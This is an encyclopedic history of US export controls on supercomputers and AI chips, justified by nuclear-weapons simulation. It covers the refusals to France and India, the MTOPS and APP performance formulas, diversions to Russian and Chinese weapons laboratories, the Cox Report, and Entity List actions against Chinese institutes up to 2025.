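# Nuclear-weapons simulation as a reason for US export controls on supercomputers and AI chips

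## What nuclear simulation needs from a computer, and how US export controls work

Nuclear-explosive simulation uses a computer to work out how a nuclear weapon would perform, in place of a test explosion or alongside one. Since the 1960s the United States has restricted sales of powerful computers to foreign buyers, partly because weapons laboratories could use them for this work. The hardware in dispute has changed from the mainframes France wanted in 1964 to the AI chips China wants now. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the present controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses.

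Fast computers have other military uses, such as codebreaking and aircraft design. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reported that nuclear weapons were the only field in which the executive branch had worked out how countries of concern might use such machines, and at what speeds. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that weapons programmes in China, India and Pakistan in particular could benefit from faster computers.

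### What the laboratories compute

A weapons laboratory may want to know whether a new design would work, whether a warhead it has already tested would still work after engineers change one of its parts or fit it to a different missile, or how decades in storage have affected an unaltered warhead.

A state does not need a supercomputer to build its first bomb. The Manhattan Project relied on large teams of people doing calculations, and *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, a 2023 trade-press article in The Next Platform, notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired the bomb without becoming supercomputing powers. Advocates of tight controls worried more that a country could build up an arsenal without ever exploding a device, as Senator John Glenn warned in 1989. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston,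 1998) describes fear of this "virtual" testing as central to the case for restricting computers. How far that fear is justified depends on how much a simulation can establish by itself.

To simulate an explosion, a program divides space into a grid of cells and time into short steps. At each step it calculates conditions in every cell from those in the cells next to it. A one-dimensional model follows a single line out from the centre and assumes that every other direction looks the same. A two-dimensional model assumes symmetry around an axis. A real warhead has joints and ages unevenly, so it has no symmetry and only a three-dimensional model can represent it. With 1,000 cells to a side, a one-dimensional grid has 1,000 cells, a two-dimensional grid has a million and a three-dimensional grid has a billion.

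Finer detail increases the work even more than that, because smaller cells also require shorter time steps. If a three-dimensional grid has *n* cells along each side, the number of cells grows as *n*³ and the number of steps roughly as *n*, so the total work grows as *n*⁴. Ten times the detail means about 10,000 times the work. A computer with 1,000 times as many processors can divide the extra cells among them, but it must still run ten times as many steps, one after another. *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies study of computing for the US weapons laboratories, uses this arithmetic in a passage that The Next Platform quotes: a simulation that now takes several weeks would take a year or more at ten times the resolution, even on a correspondingly larger machine.

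This is why the laboratories buy the fastest computers on the market and still want faster ones. In the late 1990s, US officials estimated that a full three-dimensional weapon model needed a million MTOPS or more (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit US export controls used for computers until 2006). They thought machines of a few thousand MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional modeling, but were unsure how useful.

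Two computers with the same theoretical speed may differ widely in their value to a weapons designer. Processor speeds have grown much faster than the speed at which memory supplies data, and the National Academies found that memory speed now limits a growing class of problems. Physics codes also usually need double precision (64-bit arithmetic), whereas AI mostly needs only 16 bits or fewer.

### Test data and test bans

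A simulation can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. Designers guard against this by simulating a past test and comparing the result with the measurements recorded at the time. The more a weapon differs from any that have been tested, the less they can trust its simulation.

The nuclear powers differ greatly in how many tests they have carried out. The United States conducted more than a thousand before it stopped in 1992, and China conducted 45 before it stopped in 1996. The same computer gives less trustworthy results to a country with fewer tests, because its scientists have fewer test results to check the program against. US officials in the 1990s rightly stressed that such a country will also want more computing power than others, because it has more gaps to fill by calculation.

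Skill can make up for some missing hardware. The Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons, but its industry never managed to mass-produce chips as complex as those in an ordinary Western desktop computer of the late 1980s. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), describes how Soviet users put their effort into better models and algorithms instead. The Russian side included people who had done weapons computing under an embargo, among them the head of computational mathematics at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16. They considered this approach very successful for high-priority work, though they were judging their own efforts, and little of the underlying work had appeared in the West.

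A test ban makes computing more valuable because weapons designers can no longer rely on nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 drove its members' tests underground, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would end them. The US responded with stockpile stewardship, which uses experiments and simulation to keep existing warheads reliable without nuclear tests. Its computing program began as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, and the National Academies credit it with leading the world first to terascale machines and then to petascale ones. A teraflops is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, a petaflops is 1,000 teraflops, and an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops. Sandia National Laboratories' ASCI Red passed one teraflops in 1996, and Los Alamos's Roadrunner passed one petaflops in 2008. The Next Platform reported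 that El Capitan, a $600 million machine for Lawrence Livermore, was planned to run at more than 2 exaflops. In November 2024 it reached 1.7 exaflops on the standard ranking test, well over a million times the speed of ASCI Red.

France took the same route on a smaller scale. It ended testing in January 1996 and set up a programme called Simulation the same year. A hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, was told that the programme combines models of the physics, weapons codes that bring those models together, and experiments that check both. According to CEA's *TERA*, a page by the French atomic energy commission, the commission's military division installed computers of 5 teraflops in 2001, 60 teraflops in 2005 and more than a petaflops in 2010. The stated purpose was to design and guarantee nuclear weapons without testing. In 1975, the same division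 had been unable to get permission to buy an American computer.

### The first refusals: France and India

France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and wanted a nuclear force independent of NATO, which Washington opposed. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) directed the agencies that controlled exports to prevent any sale of equipment that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and delivery systems, or that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The memorandum did not mention computers.

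Within months, the French commission was interested in powerful new computers that Control Data Corporation and IBM had announced. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, written in late 1964 or soon after, Rusk asked whether blocking two computer sales would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade, and he wanted more time to decide. In the same letter, he urged the White House to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, which the US Atomic Energy Commission thought was of marginal importance to the French programme. A 1959 agreement covered the uranium, but no agreement covered the computers.

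*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965, though another French account puts it in May 1966. The refusal was public by July 1966, when the Financial Times' *France’s Tests Cost of Nuclear Centre in the Pacific Is High* reported a US veto on large Control Data and IBM machines. The newspaper expected the veto to slow work on France's most sophisticated weapons, and considered it one reason the French government was pushing to create its own computer industry.

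That October the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise. The civil side of the French commission could buy American computers and, according to Mounier-Kuhn's chronology, received a Control Data 6600 a year later. The embargo on the military division remained, but France still exploded its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1968.

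The policy was still in force in 1975, when Control Data applied to sell its more advanced 7600 to the French weapons programme. In *Cooperation with France*, a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recalled that Fowler had also cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a barrier to such sales. They saw little basis for that reading and based the ban on the 1964 policy alone. By May 1976 Kissinger was recommending an exception, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that the French programme was so advanced that a refusal would not stop it, "though it may slow that process somewhat", and that the French might link together less powerful American computers they already owned. President Ford marked no decision on the memorandum. Kissinger thus expected a computer embargo to have only a modest effect on an established nuclear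 power, but he also wanted the sale to go through for diplomatic reasons.

India wanted US supercomputers to predict the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) describes a year of deadlock over a machine that could also be used to design nuclear weapons. Some Americans also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. Negotiators agreed on safeguards in December 1986. A letter from Washington, which the US ambassador delivered to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi on 25 March 1987, made the sale conditional on those safeguards (National Security Archive, 1987).

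India still did not get the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 it had asked for. Washington thought that model too sophisticated to release "for security reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, and in October 1987 India accepted a lesser system. In the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a minister confirmed to the upper house of parliament that the United States would release the X-MP/14 or its equivalent, and maintained that this met India's needs.

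In 1987, "security" covered both Indian nuclear weapons and Soviet spying, and the public statements do not separate the two. The nuclear motive is much clearer in the next Indian case. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered a $10 million Cray, and the two governments then argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missile work. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The computer, which used 11-year-old technology, sat in a Wisconsin factory, and Cray could not find another buyer.

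### Three ways to restrict a computer

An export licence is the government's written permission for a particular sale abroad. A presumption of denial means officials will refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Most goods under the EAR need no licence for most destinations, but a computer may need one because of its performance, its buyer or its use.

Performance is the easiest criterion to apply. BIS publishes a list of controlled goods with a technical threshold for each, and a computer or chip above the threshold needs a licence for certain countries. India's two Crays fell on either side of a similar but informal threshold. Johnston recounts that after Japan began making supercomputers in the early 1980s, Washington negotiated a safeguard plan with it in 1984. Under the plan, a working group led by the Commerce Department settled cases with the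 manufacturers through guidelines and talks. This worked for some years because the machines were huge and few, and needed constant help from the maker. Industry then lobbied for a fixed definition, and Congress wrote one into a trade act in 1988. A fixed threshold gives sellers certainty, but it goes out of date as ordinary computers reach it.

BIS can also restrict named buyers through its Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, usually with a presumption of denial. An entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, so even an ordinary office computer needs a licence if it is going to a listed laboratory such as the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. This works only if the seller knows who the real customer is, so a front company or reseller can defeat it.

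An end-use control applies to any item meant for a forbidden purpose, however slow the computer and whether or not the buyer is on a restricted list. The United States applied this logic to France after 1966, when two divisions of one French commission wanted the same kind of computer and only the weapons-design division was barred from having it. The modern version dates from the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of 1990. Under it, as Johnston explains, an exporter must apply for a licence once the Commerce Department gives notice that an item may be meant for work on weapons of mass destruction. The EAR put the same duty on an exporter who already knows of such a use. End-use controls address the nuclear concern most directly, but they are also the hardest to enforce. The owner of a general-purpose computer can switch it from weather forecasting to warhead simulation without moving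 it, so an inspector cannot establish how it is used by confirming where it is.

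## Limits on computer speed, from the early 1990s to 2006

From 1991 to 2006, the US government decided which computers needed an export licence mainly by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could apply a speed limit without finding out what a foreign buyer intended to do with the machine. But the limit could hold back weapons work only if weapons designers needed the fastest computers and could not get the same speed some other way. During the 1990s it became harder to believe that they had no other way.

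### How officials rated a computer

The rating, formally called composite theoretical performance, came from a calculation on paper, and nobody had to run a test program. The exporter first rated each processor by multiplying its peak rate *R*, in millions of operations per second, by an adjustment *L* for word length (*WL*, the number of bits in the numbers it handles):

TP = *R* × *L*, where *L* = 1/3 + *WL*/96

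At 64 bits *L* is exactly 1, at 32 bits it is 2/3 and at 16 bits it is 1/2. The exporter then combined the processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the rule for processors that share a memory, which counts the fastest in full and the others at three-quarters:

CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + … + TPₙ)

A computer with four processors, each doing 500 million 64-bit operations a second, has a rating of 500 + 0.75 × 1,500 = 1,625 MTOPS. If the processors handled only 32-bit numbers, the rating would be about 1,083. If the owner of the 64-bit machine later added two more processors, its rating would rise to 2,375.

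In 1992 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, defined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Ordinary engineering workstations reached that speed within a year. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 in February 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), attributes the lower figure to Japanese objections, whereas Johnston attributes it to lobbying by nonproliferation advocates at the US arms control agency. Manufacturers kept pressing for a higher threshold. A Sun Microsystems witness told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months, so a long licence review could take up much of a model's sales period.

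### The four tiers of 1995

On 5 October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. It took effect in January 1996.

| Tier | Main countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia | Never |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
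| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, with refusal almost certain |

End-use controls still covered computers of any speed intended for weapons work, but the exporter now had to judge whether a customer in Russia or China was civilian. According to GAO, the number of computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

The 7,000 MTOPS threshold came from *Building on the Basics*, a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned it, and it came out in November 1995, a month after the announcement. They argued that a computer becomes hard to control when it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. About two years after a model goes on open sale, customers begin to replace it and the maker loses track of the old machines,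 some of which would reach countries of concern. They concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Enforcing a lower threshold, they argued, would burden the industry and discredit export controls in general.

In September 1998 GAO reported that the study offered no empirical evidence for this. The Stanford team had not measured the leakage or estimated what it would cost to stop. Their tests were also vague, since the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The government had asked the team to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but Goodman explained that they had not done so because the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had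 asked it to. Energy Department scientists had already gathered information on how foreign programmes could use fast computers for nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department acknowledged that this information played no part in the decision. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

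GAO also concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This does not fully answer the Stanford argument, which was mainly about American computers passing through resellers and second-hand sales. GAO's stronger objection was that the government had relaxed the control without first studying the effect on nuclear weapons, which had been used to justify it.

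The Energy Department's study of June 1998 came two and a half years after the rules changed. According to the study, China could gain the most and Russia less, and India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because their nuclear tests in May 1998 had given them data.

### Sales to Russia and China

In 1996 Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, tried to buy computers from Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Its officials said they needed the machines to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable once testing ended. The US administration refused both applications. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that Minatom had bought several Silicon Graphics machines for the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory without an export licence. He boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

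Johnston gives the computers' speed as about 4,500 MTOPS, and cites a GAO estimate that the laboratory could reach 9,000 or even 14,000 by linking them. Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said that the Russians had described the purpose as environmental science. He said his company had been naive not to recognise the customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, which is another name for Chelyabinsk-70. The Commerce Department's 1995 directory of Russian defence businesses listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility. In 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to a $1 million fine.

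The other main Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16 in the town of Sarov, also received IBM computers, 17 by GAO's count. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government at first insisted on getting the machines back. After two years of negotiation, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, Russia agreed instead to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

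Chinese buyers had less need to deceive, because a civilian customer could import up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. In April 1997 the head of US export administration, William Reinsch, told Congress that China had 47 American supercomputers. By June there were reports of hundreds. Johnston writes that Chinese customers bought systems of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the 2,000 threshold, and then added processor boards to exceed it. However, government agencies told GAO that they had no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine.

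*High Performance Computers* (1999), a chapter of the report on technology transfers to China by a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, traces one sale. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun computer to a scientific institute in Beijing, but the machine changed hands before delivery and went to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute. China's trade ministry first denied that the Changsha institute had links with the military. It then told the US embassy that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company, Yuanwang, which was reportedly part of the state commission for defence technology. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997.

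Congress responded to the Russian and Chinese sales in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed that same month despite his administration's objections. An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the arms control agency had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to check on each of these computers after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait 180 days.

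The delivery checks achieved little in China. Under a June 1998 agreement, the Chinese government treated US requests for a check as non-binding, required one of its own ministries to carry out the check, and allowed no checks more than six months after a computer arrived. US officials had completed one check by mid-November 1998.

### The Cox Report

The Cox Report, published in declassified form in May 1999, warned that China might have received 603 American computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS since 1996. That figure is an upper limit. It includes 146 machines exported without a licence in 1996 and 1997, 23 that the government licensed for export between 1994 and 1998, and 434 that exporters had told the Commerce Department they intended to send in the first nine months of 1998. Most of the machines were at the slower end, below 4,000 MTOPS.

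The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and was "almost certain" to use American ones. It considered computers rated at 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional models. Full three-dimensional models needed a million MTOPS, but the committee thought the slower computers might still help China exploit stolen American warhead designs without further testing.

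The committee's own figures and admissions weaken its case. The two fastest American computers licensed for China, both approved in 1998, ran at no more than 12,800 MTOPS, about one-eightieth of what the committee said a full three-dimensional model required. China had also built its own 10,000 MTOPS computer, the Galaxy III, in 1997, using Western chips. The committee conceded that such computers are not necessary for designing nuclear warheads and that it had only limited information on how China used them. Its judgement about American machines therefore rested largely on China's need for computing power after so few nuclear tests.

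That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it does not show that any of the 603 computers reached a weapons designer. CAEP, the most obvious nuclear customer, had been on the Entity List since 1997. The clearest nuclear diversion among the committee's Chinese cases dated from 1992, when a Texas company illegally shipped computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory. The company later paid a $10,000 fine. In December 1999 a group of Stanford scholars, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published an assessment of the whole Cox Report. They concluded that some important facts were wrong and a number of its conclusions were unwarranted.

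### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

The limits kept rising after the Cox Report. A July 1999 decision raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised it to 28,000, and by then the separate, lower limit for military buyers no longer existed. Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001, and George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of the chips was rated at 190,000. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1995 rules.

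Clusters, as well as faster chips, made the limits harder to maintain. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to share one job. Each computer could be below the limit when it left the United States, and the buyer could then connect them into a faster machine. In April 1998 Los Alamos built a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 commercial processors, for $150,000. The Cox Report put its speed at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times what a Chinese civilian could then import without a licence. Under the official rules, exporters did not add together the speeds of computers joined by standard networks, so a cluster had the same rating as its fastest computer.

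Clusters were not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Tuned programs on a Cray could reach 80 to 90 per cent of its peak speed, but on parallel machines, which spread a job over many simpler processors, they typically reached 10 to 20 per cent. In a physics simulation each cell depends on its neighbours, so the processors waste much of their time waiting for data from one another. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, estimated that a user could link computers totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and, after six months to a year of work, get roughly the performance of a single 20,000 MTOPS machine on a limited set of problems. Government and industry experts who met in October 1997 thought the necessary software would take a "rogue state" several years. A weapons programme therefore needed time and programming skill to use a cluster, but the export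 limit could not stop it from building one. The American weapons laboratories were also moving to parallel machines, with thousands of commercial processors on faster, specially built networks.

MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of single machines. Its formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had acquired to handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated the processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula undervalued vector supercomputers, whose custom processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which were better suited to many weapons problems. Each time the government raised the limit to exempt ordinary servers, it also exempted vector machines with the same rating but far more military value.

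GAO called the measure outdated in December 2000, and two expert panels recommended abandoning it the following year. The panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought no other measure would work either. Clinton also favoured ending the controls altogether, but the fiscal 1998 act prevented this. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

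The government instead changed the formula. Adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced MTOPS for computers in April 2006, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

*R* is the number of such operations a processor can perform per second, in trillions. *W* is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, that roughly reflects how much of its peak speed each type achieves in practice. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75 WT. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, such as a chip built only for the shorter numbers common in AI, scores zero.

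The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples. An AMD processor running at 2.6 billion cycles a second, with two operations per cycle, has an *R* of 0.0052 and scores 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3, which joins 4,096 of these processors through Cray's own network, scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. A cluster of four-processor servers with similar processors, linked by Ethernet, the standard office network, scores 0.00624 WT whether it has ten servers or a thousand. Officials did not try to bring clusters back under control with the new measure. They had set the limit partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and they concentrated on vector machines and specially built networks, which they believed they could still deny.

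Congress had required the president to assess all the military uses of the computers he was exempting from licensing, and the effect on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that he had not done so, and that officials could not document how they had chosen the new limit of 0.75 WT. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The president's report listed nuclear weapons design and simulation among the possible uses, but said that most computers used for the military purposes it listed were already below the old limit. The Defense Department answered that a complete list of military uses was impractical and that computers become obsolete in three to six years. GAO replied that a computer no longer useful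 to the US government could still have military value for another country.

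## Blocking named Chinese institutes since 1997

The Entity List became more important as the speed limits rose, because officials do not have to rewrite an entry whenever ordinary computers improve. They must still keep track of the names that listed organisations use when buying.

### How an entry works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), a majority vote can add an organisation. Removing it or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep an organisation on the list.

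The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. It does not have to show that the organisation broke a law or misused an American product. BIS gives no advance notice, because a buyer could use it to rush purchases or set up new aliases. BIS publishes short reasons, often a sentence or two, and keeps the evidence private.

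Entries for computing organisations generally cover everything subject to the EAR, and sellers cannot use the exceptions that often make a licence application unnecessary. The licence requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the purchaser, the end user or a middleman, and it covers resale inside China as well as shipment from the United States. Each entry also sets how officials review applications, which may be case by case, with a presumption of denial, or under a policy of denial. The listed organisation can still buy Chinese products that fall outside the EAR.

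### CAEP and its other names

The list began in February 1997 as a tool against weapons of mass destruction. On 30 June the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002) added CAEP, the two Russian weapons laboratories, and nuclear centres in India, Pakistan and Israel. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that Congress had pressed for the names after learning of the Russian purchases and of China's many American supercomputers. The director of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against proliferation, called the list "a baby step" and thought it came too late because some of the organisations already had supercomputers.

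The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) lists CAEP under its older name, the Ninth Academy, along with 15 institutes and facilities. Most, including the Southwest Computing Center, are in or near Mianyang in Sichuan, but the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics is in Beijing. The notice gives no reasons for individual entries. In the bureau's fact sheet *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), William Reinsch said they were all listed because they were involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Neither document discusses what a computer could do for CAEP, and officials did not need to make that argument because CAEP's job was to design nuclear weapons.

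US officials later tried to keep the list up to date with CAEP's aliases and affiliates. In May 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) added "902 Institute" as an alias for CAEP's institute of nuclear physics and chemistry. Officials revised the entry four more times between 2010 and 2012. In June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added ten organisations owned by, operated by or directly affiliated with CAEP. They included a computational science centre in Beijing, a high-pressure physics centre and several trading companies. One of these, China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation, shared three addresses with CAEP, its parent organisation, but was listed 23 years later than CAEP.

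The 2020 notice also changed the policy for reviewing applications to sell to CAEP from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Until then, the rules had allowed officials to judge each sale to China's nuclear-weapons designers on its merits, though they may not have approved any.

### Tianhe-2 and the refusal to Intel

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the centres housed. BIS wrote that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", the most specific nuclear reason in any of its Chinese supercomputing listings.

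In the EAR that phrase covers research, design, manufacture, testing and maintenance of a nuclear device, so it is broader than simulation. BIS published no evidence for the belief. National supercomputing centres serve many civilian users, and even if the belief was correct, BIS did not state in the notice how much of the machines' time went to weapons. BIS also chose case-by-case review, the mildest form, for all four organisations. In the same notice it set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses that it linked to the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

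By then the government had stopped the most important sale. Tianhe-2 had been the world's fastest computer since June 2013, running at 33.9 petaflops on the standard ranking test with 80,000 Intel processors. NUDT planned to use newer Intel chips to roughly double the machine's theoretical peak speed, to about 100 petaflops. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply the project through Inspur, a Chinese server maker, and then refused to grant one, as Intel disclosed in April 2015.

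Within about a year, China had built a faster machine than the blocked upgrade would have produced. In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi reached 93 petaflops on the ranking test, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, using only Chinese-designed processors. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, credits their design to the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi. The refusal gave China a stronger reason to pay for this generation of Sunway processors, but it explains only part of the success, because a supercomputer in Jinan was already running on an earlier generation in 2011.

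NUDT itself took longer. It designed an accelerator called the Matrix-2000 to replace some of the Intel chips, and the rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in the June 2018 ranking at 61.4 petaflops. It still used Intel's older main processors. Its theoretical peak was about 100 petaflops, which NUDT had originally planned to reach in 2015. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed this one project by two or three years.

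The ranking test may overstate how well the new processors replaced Intel's for weapons work, because it depends little on memory speed. On a second test that depends more on memory, TaihuLight reached about 0.37 petaflops in 2016, compared with 0.58 for the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2. Some weapons programs could therefore have run more slowly on TaihuLight than on Tianhe-2, despite its higher ranking.

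In October 2021 the trade press reported that China had two machines capable of more than an exaflops, a new Sunway and NUDT's Tianhe-3, both with Chinese processors. In May 2022 Frontier became the first American machine to pass that mark in the official ranking. China submitted neither of its machines to the ranking, so their speeds are less certain than those of TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A. Even so, the refusal did not keep China from building some of the fastest computers in the world.

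### Broader reasons from 2019 to 2025

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Jiangnan Institute and Sugon, a commercial manufacturer, to the Entity List for their military ties. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names both, along with NUDT, as leaders of China's effort to develop exascale computers, those meant to exceed one exaflops. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Jiangnan Institute. BIS also listed the chip company Higon because Sugon owned most of it, and two further companies because Higon had stakes in them.

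The 2019 notice mentions nuclear weapons only where BIS restates why it had listed NUDT. There it refers to computers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". This wording is narrower than the 2015 phrase because it identifies simulation as the nuclear use, but broader because it adds all other military simulation, which the 2015 notice had not mentioned.

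BIS also revealed that NUDT had kept buying after 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses that were not on the list. The alias was little more than a transliteration, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence science and technology" and Hunan is the province where the university is based. BIS added the alias and the addresses to NUDT's entry, and the revised entry carried a presumption of denial for licence applications.

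The April 2021 listings targeted the Chinese suppliers that had made substitution possible. They covered the processor designer Phytium, two organisations behind the Sunway chips, and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the listings in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) by stating that the seven support China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The "and/or" meant that BIS did not have to allege nuclear work by any particular one of them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was equally general in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), where she described supercomputers as vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" and gave nuclear and hypersonic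 weapons as examples.

In October 2022, BIS extended the restrictions on 28 listed organisations to certain goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2023, according to TechNode's *US imposes export restrictions on 31 Chinese companies* (2023), it listed a Shanghai company because its cloud supercomputing service supported hypersonic research. Hypersonic weapons are missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and designers use supercomputers to model the air flowing around them.

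By 2025 the nuclear reason had dropped out of the computing entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), issued in March, covers three groups:

- Six subsidiaries of Inspur, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use.
- Four suppliers involved in exascale computers, which had also provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a related company, for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

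BIS observed that exascale machines can run "large-scale simulations" but did not say what they would simulate. Nuclear weapons were a factor in its other listings that day. *BIS Adds Over 80 Companies to Entity List* (2025), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, says one aim of the whole batch was to impair nuclear activities in Pakistan that are outside international safeguards.

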